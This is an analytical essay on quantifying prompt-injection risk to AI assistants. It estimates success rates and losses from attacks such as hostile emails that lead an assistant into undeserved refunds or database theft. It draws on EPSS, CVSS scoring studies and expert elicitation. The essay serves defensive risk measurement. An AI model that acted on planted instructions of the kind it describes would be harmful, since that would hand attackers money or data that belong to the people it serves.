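An analyst needs three figures from systems with much the same model, tools and defences over the same period: the number of hostile items the models read, the number of harmful actions that followed, and the money lost. Dividing harmful actions by hostile items gives the exploitation probability, and dividing losses by harmful actions gives the severity. The exposure weight also requires the number of systems, including those that had no incidents.

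The main kinds of public data in 2026 each lack at least one of these counts.

| Source | Hostile items | Successes | Losses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMail-Inject*, first phase | 370,724 emails | 3,018 | None | The assistant was simulated |
| AI developers' system cards | Test attacks | Reported as rates | None | Testers staged the attacks |
| Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub | 43 in 142.7 million items | Unknown | Unknown | A text search can't show whether an agent obeyed |
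| FBI complaints of business email compromise, 2025 | Unknown | 24,768 complaints | $3.046 billion | The totals don't separate out attacks on AI systems |

Public incident databases collect cases that someone noticed and reported, so they list successful attacks but not the total needed to calculate a rate. If a database listed 12 fraudulent payments by AI assistants in a year, the annual rate would be 1.2% with 1,000 assistants in use and 0.012% with 100,000. If victims reported only one case in ten, both rates would be ten times too low. Vendors' disclosures, such as Barracuda's report on phishing emails, have a similar gap.

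Laboratory tests record both attempts and successes, but an analyst can't simply pool their results. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code, attack texts or other materials, along with 11 benchmarks. The studies measured success differently, and few tested defences against attackers who adapt. Most of the evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools in single-agent systems, with less on attacks that persist or involve several agents. Ten of the 11 benchmarks are associated with studies in the review, so they add little independent evidence. Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps describe only the studies they selected. For the office assistant, the row for the supplier's agent would be among the hardest to calibrate from such tests.

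A company's own records can help it check forecasts of frequent, small losses. The shop's 40 hostile emails a month and 2% success rate imply 9.6 undeserved refunds a year. If that forecast is right, the shop should find between 4 and 16 refunds in about 97% of years. A count of 25 would show that the forecast was too low. But if the true average were 14.4, 50% above the forecast, the count would still fall between 4 and 16 about 70% of the time. All this assumes that the shop notices every undeserved refund.

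One company's records cover too little time to estimate how often rare losses occur. At a rate of 0.001 thefts of the customer database a month, the shop would wait 83 years on average for the first. A thousand comparable shops would together have about 12 thefts a year, which would be enough for a rough estimate if they shared their records.

### A precedent from ordinary software

Companies already share attack records in this way for ordinary software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes for free, covers flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of known flaws. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target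 doesn't have the flaw, so EPSS forecasts something closer to exposure than to the exploitation probability.

The attack records came from four organisations that run intrusion detectors or decoy systems around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded 6.4 million pairs, each consisting of a flaw and a date on which someone attacked it. Attackers targeted 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. Jacobs and colleagues described each flaw by 1,477 variables, such as its vendor, its age, the availability of exploit code and the number of mentions on Twitter. They trained a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

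A test of the model compared every flaw's score as of 1 December 2022 with the attacks of the next 30 days. The table shows how a company would have fared under different rules for choosing which flaws to fix. The last column is partly calculated from the published figures.

| Fix every flaw with | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that were attacked |
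|---|---|---|---|
| A CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| An EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | About 46% |
| An EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| An entry in the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

EPSS covered the same share of attacked flaws as the CVSS rule with about an eighth of the work. Jacobs and colleagues also plotted its probabilities against observed frequencies, and the two agreed. They report a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.0162, which they call very low. But attacks are so rare that giving every flaw the same 4% probability would score about 0.04. EPSS reduced that error by about 60%, which is a good result but less striking than the raw score looks on its own.

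FIRST's expert group has kept revising the model. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announces version 5, released on 15 June 2026, which covers more than 318,000 flaws. It scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, on a measure of ranking where a random guess gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. These are the developer's own figures. Version 3 scored 0.779 on a similar measure, but on older attack data, so its higher score doesn't show that the model has become worse.

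### Early warning is a harder test

However, an independent study, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. It examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. Of those that later entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, fewer than 20% had ever had an EPSS score above 50% beforehand.

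That result is compatible with good calibration. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws with a 2% chance of attack and ten with a 70% chance. On average, attackers would exploit about 20 of the first group and 7 of the second. About three quarters of the exploited flaws would have had a score of 2%, even though every score was correct.

The two studies also set different tasks. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, about two thirds as many as in the full six and a half years, so most of that month's targets had probably been attacked before. Recognising a flaw that is already under attack is easier than predicting the first attack. Anyone who claims that an attack surface metric predicts incidents should likewise separate new kinds of attack from repeats, because a metric might do well on repeats and still miss the new attacks, which operators most need to know about.

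### Why EPSS does not transfer directly

EPSS now needs an entry in the CVE catalogue for each flaw it scores. The first version used only 16 variables and ran in a spreadsheet, so anyone could score an unpublished flaw with it. From version 2, its developers gave that up for greater accuracy. EchoLeak has a CVE number because it was a flaw in a Microsoft product, but many prompt injection weaknesses belong to one company's combination of model, instructions and tools, and never get a number. Even a public CVE number may have no record in the catalogue, and Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 such numbers on 5 October 2026. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes a companion measure, the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw, but it also concerns catalogued vulnerabilities.

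The detectors are a further obstacle because they mostly recognise attacks by known signatures. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that an attack without a signature goes unrecorded. An attacker can phrase a planted instruction in many ways, so few fixed signatures would match it.

Software flaws also change more slowly than language models can. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median rate of repair was 15.5% of open vulnerabilities a month, so attack data remain relevant for some time. A model provider can change the model behind thousands of assistants in one day. The success rate of attacks may then rise or fall for all of them together, and every forecast based on the old model may be wrong in the same direction. Records from 10,000 assistants that share a model are therefore not 10,000 independent observations.

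A flaw can have a high EPSS score and still be unlikely to be exploited at a particular company. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws appear in attacks on at most one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% appear in attacks on more than one in ten. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws on a laptop to get the chance that at least one "will be exploited". If the attacks are independent, this gives the chance that someone attacks at least one of those flaws somewhere, but the laptop's owner wants to know the chance of an attack on that laptop.

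The data-sharing arrangement is the part most worth copying. More than 170 people take part in the expert group, and companies contribute private detection records to a model whose scores are public. Operators of AI assistants could similarly report a few monthly totals, each labelled with the model version: tasks run, hostile items found, harmful actions confirmed and money lost. They could also run decoy assistants, with real mailboxes and dummy payment tools, to learn which hostile emails arrive and which ones work.

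Such a scheme would be calibrated only to the events its members can detect. When EPSS's developers added malware activity to the attack data for version 4, the score corresponding to a given amount of repair work shifted. Empirical Security's *EPSS* says the shift probably came from the new data, not from a decision to change the scale. Similarly, if a pool of operators got better at detecting hijacked assistants, its estimated success rates could rise even if the attacks stayed the same.

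### How far scorers agree

Until someone pools such records, analysts have to rely on judgement, as Van hamme and colleagues do for every likelihood rating in *MATRA*. They try to limit the error by using coarse scales and rating each step separately, so that others can check the ratings. They also suggest that test results or operating logs could improve the calibration. OWASP's mitigation factors in AIVSS are provisional because no one has pooled these records yet.

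Research on CVSS gives the best indication of how much such judgements vary. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who each scored four out of ten vulnerabilities. They were inconsistent on the attack vector, user interaction and scope fields. They disagreed even on very common flaws, such as writing outside the memory a program has reserved. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of those 59 changed a severity rating.

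The 68% is a share of people, not of ratings. If it includes anyone who changed at least one of four ratings, a 25% chance of changing each rating, independently of the others, would produce the same figure (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%). The researchers had also looked for vulnerabilities that might divide opinion, so people might disagree less about a random selection. But the researchers concentrated on fields that depend little on the surrounding system. They avoided relying on the impact fields because scorers in a pilot survey said they lacked the context to judge them. An analyst needs that kind of context to rate the damage an AI agent could do.

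More training may not solve the problem. Wunder and colleagues found that scoring errors had more to do with the fields than with the scorers' experience or knowledge of the documentation, although 30% of the participants had never read it. While 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

Wunder and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with similar results. In a 2015 study of an older version of CVSS, Holm and Afridi asked 384 people to score vulnerabilities from the US government's database, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the official one. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues compared how security experts, security students and computer science students scored 30 vulnerabilities. The computer science students were least accurate, but the other two groups' scores also varied widely. The study left out the scope field because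 even CVSS's designers disagreed about how to fill it in. Microsoft and NIST later disagreed over the same field when scoring EchoLeak.

Replacing human scorers with AI systems doesn't clearly help. The AI systems that Mansour Bahar and Wazan used matched the official CVSS ratings for seven of nine known flaws, but they matched the official SSVC ratings in every field for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the SSVC differences mainly to changes since the official assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain the changed exploitation rating for two flaws, but the other six differed on questions such as technical impact. One would expect this gap between the two scales if the systems had memorised the CVSS ratings.

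Scoring systems also disagree with each other. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system, the Exploitability Index, on the 600 Microsoft flaws. They found very low correlation between the systems and little agreement on which flaws to prioritize. Some disagreement is natural, since CVSS rates severity and EPSS forecasts attacks. But agreement with one existing system can't establish that a new metric is accurate, because the metric would then disagree with the others.

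### Scoring the experts

Structured elicitation replaces one expert's opinion with those of several experts whom the organiser has tested. In Roger Cooke's classical model, a well-known version, experts first answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the 95th.

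With 20 questions, the ideal counts for the four ranges are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the ideal by at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores about 0.97. One whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, scores about 0.000001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by answering "between 0% and 100%" most of the time. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can set it to zero if the calibration score is below a chosen threshold.

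For the office assistant, suitable questions might cover the results of a finished but unpublished attack test, the number of emails the filter quarantined last month, and the share of dummy frauds that staff refused. Published benchmark results are less suitable because an expert may remember them. The experts then answer the questions that matter, such as how often the supplier's agent will pass on a hostile message, and the organiser combines their answers using the weights.

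The method can expose overconfidence, but it doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Someone who predicts test results well may be worse at predicting whether real attackers will succeed, because most successful attacks are unknown and so few can be used as test questions.

### Five tests a metric can fail

A metric doesn't need perfect inputs to be useful, but it should pass five tests. The table gives the closest published evidence for each.

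| Test | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|
| Two assessors get similar results | CVSS scorers often disagree |
| Splitting an entry point changes nothing | The formulas decide this without an experiment |
| A proven defence lowers the score | Jamshidi and colleagues report lower values for parts of their OpenClaw metric |
| The ranking survives plausible changes of weights | Manadhata and colleagues' mail servers almost always passed, but their file servers failed |
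| Higher scores go with more attacks later | EPSS passes for attempted attacks on software flaws |

For the first test, both assessors should start from the same logs and draw up their own inventories, since differences between inventories may matter more than differences between ratings. Raw agreement can mislead when a scoring system has few bands. AIVSS rates seven of its ten worked examples Critical and three High. Two assessors assigning bands at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so agreement on 60% of findings would be barely better than chance. Two people labelled tools for *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* and settled their disagreements, so their final labels don't show whether another pair would choose the same ones.

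The sum R = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ passes the second test if the exposure weights are measured flows. The OpenClaw formula fails because listing one entry point as two with the same four ratings doubles its contribution. *MATRA* passes because it uses only the easiest route to each objective. Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack-defence tree also takes the highest score, but it fails because it sets attack complexity by majority. Listing the hospital assistant's one high-complexity route as four would lower the score, just as discovering three new routes would.

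The evidence on defences is weaker than it looks. Jamshidi and colleagues measured boundary instability, which combines how often each internal security check fails with the impact of failure. It rose from 0.18 in ordinary use to 0.46 under attack, and defences reduced it to 0.29. Privilege drift, the authority an agent gains during a task, rose from 0.03 to 0.21 under attack, and defences reduced it to 0.09. That is a reduction of 0.12, although the paper elsewhere gives it as 0.02. They accept a defence only if the total attack surface also shrinks, but they publish no value for that total. A metric that includes the measured attack success rate will also fall whenever a defence lowers that rate, if nothing else changes. A more demanding test would calculate the score from the system's design and then check it against attacks not used in the calculation.

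The fifth test matters most and has the least evidence for AI agents. Jamshidi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.235 between attacker capability and privilege drift, which they describe as a positive relationship. With nine observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Their correlation of 0.635 between risk and the number of tokens used is also slightly below that threshold. Van hamme and colleagues leave the use of test data and logs to future work. Manadhata and colleagues' comparison with Microsoft's bulletins used severity ratings, not attacks.

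A company with many assistants could run this test itself. It would score 20 of them, then give testers who don't know the scores the same number of days to attack each one. If the testers don't carry out more successful attacks, or more costly ones, on the assistants with higher scores, the metric is not measuring the company's risk from attacks.

### How quickly the estimates go out of date

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that EPSS version 3 lost only a little accuracy in two years. The model also performed about equally well whether Jacobs and colleagues trained it on the latest six months of data or on the latest one, two or three years. Attackers' preferences among software flaws seem fairly stable, even though the particular flaws they choose change.

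There is less reason to expect the success rate of prompt injection to stay stable. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Sonnet, one new version cut it by a factor of 38. If the shop changes its model every three months and grants 0.8 undeserved refunds a month, each version will produce only about 2.4 before the next one replaces it, too few to calibrate the success rate from experience.

The inputs go out of date at different rates. The cost of a refund may hold for years and the number of hostile emails may change gradually, but the success probability can change overnight. The shop should therefore repeat its attack tests after every change to the model, instructions or filters, and recount hostile emails every few months. It can combine email counts from different model versions, but should keep the success rates for each version separate. A provider may update a model without changing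 its name, so the shop also needs to run a small set of attacks every week to detect such changes.

### When teams are rewarded for a low score

A team whose bonus depends on the metric can lower it without making the system safer. Under fixed weights, the team can merge two public mailboxes into one entry point and halve their contribution. Using measured flows prevents this. Under AIVSS, recording an approval step as strong mitigation lowers the score much more than recording it as reduced autonomy. A written rule about where to record each defence prevents the team from choosing whichever gives the lower score.

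Reporting only the favourable test results is harder to detect. Suppose the true attack success rate is 2% and a team runs ten tests of 50 attacks each. Each test has about a 36% chance of having no successes, so the team has a 99% chance of getting at least one such test to report. All ten tests together would show about ten successes in 500 attacks. The company should require teams to register each test before it starts and to report all of them. Better still, a separate group should choose the attacks and keep some of them secret, because a team that knows the attacks can train a filter to recognise them.

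Blocking legitimate work also lowers the score. The OpenClaw defences reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 93% to 89% and raised the typical delay from 420 to 468 milliseconds. Those effects may be acceptable, but a team rewarded only for security could block far more tasks and add much longer delays. Jamshidi and colleagues deal with this by setting limits on delay, energy use and lost tasks before they compare defences.

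Attackers can also respond to a published score. Jacobs and colleagues consider whether attackers might plant misleading data in the sources EPSS uses, such as GitHub, or switch to flaws with low scores because companies leave them unfixed. They knew of no evidence of either. An AI company that published its scores for each entry point would give attackers a similar guide, so it may prefer to publish the total and show the individual scores only to auditors.

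### Relative scores and absolute losses

Given the available data, analysts have good reason to use the metric only to compare versions of one system, as Howard and colleagues did with their quotient. Many errors then cancel, such as underestimating every exposure weight by the same factor. Analysts also avoid publishing a dollar figure that managers may treat as more certain than it is.

The errors cancel only if they affect both versions equally. A version that adds long-term memory will look safer than it is if the company has underestimated the risk from planted notes, because the old version's score doesn't contain that error. Companies often compare versions because they have added a feature, and their estimates are least accurate for new features.

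Budgeting and insurance also require absolute figures. An insurer that covers 1,000 shops like the one in the example, at 0.001 thefts a month and a mean loss of $86,000, should expect to pay about $1 million a year, or $1,032 per shop. If thefts are ten times as frequent, that rises to $10,320 per shop. A score that rates one shop half as risky as another supports a discount but doesn't help the insurer set the price. The insurer also has to know how many shops use the same model, because one new attack could turn an average of 12 thefts a year into hundreds in a month.

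A company that pays $1,000 a month for a filter is assuming that the filter prevents at least that much harm, even if it never states the expected loss. For refunds, the company can check that assumption against its own records within a year or two. It can't do this for a stolen database, so it should give the insurer or budget holder a range of possible losses and explain both ends, until enough companies share their records to narrow the range.
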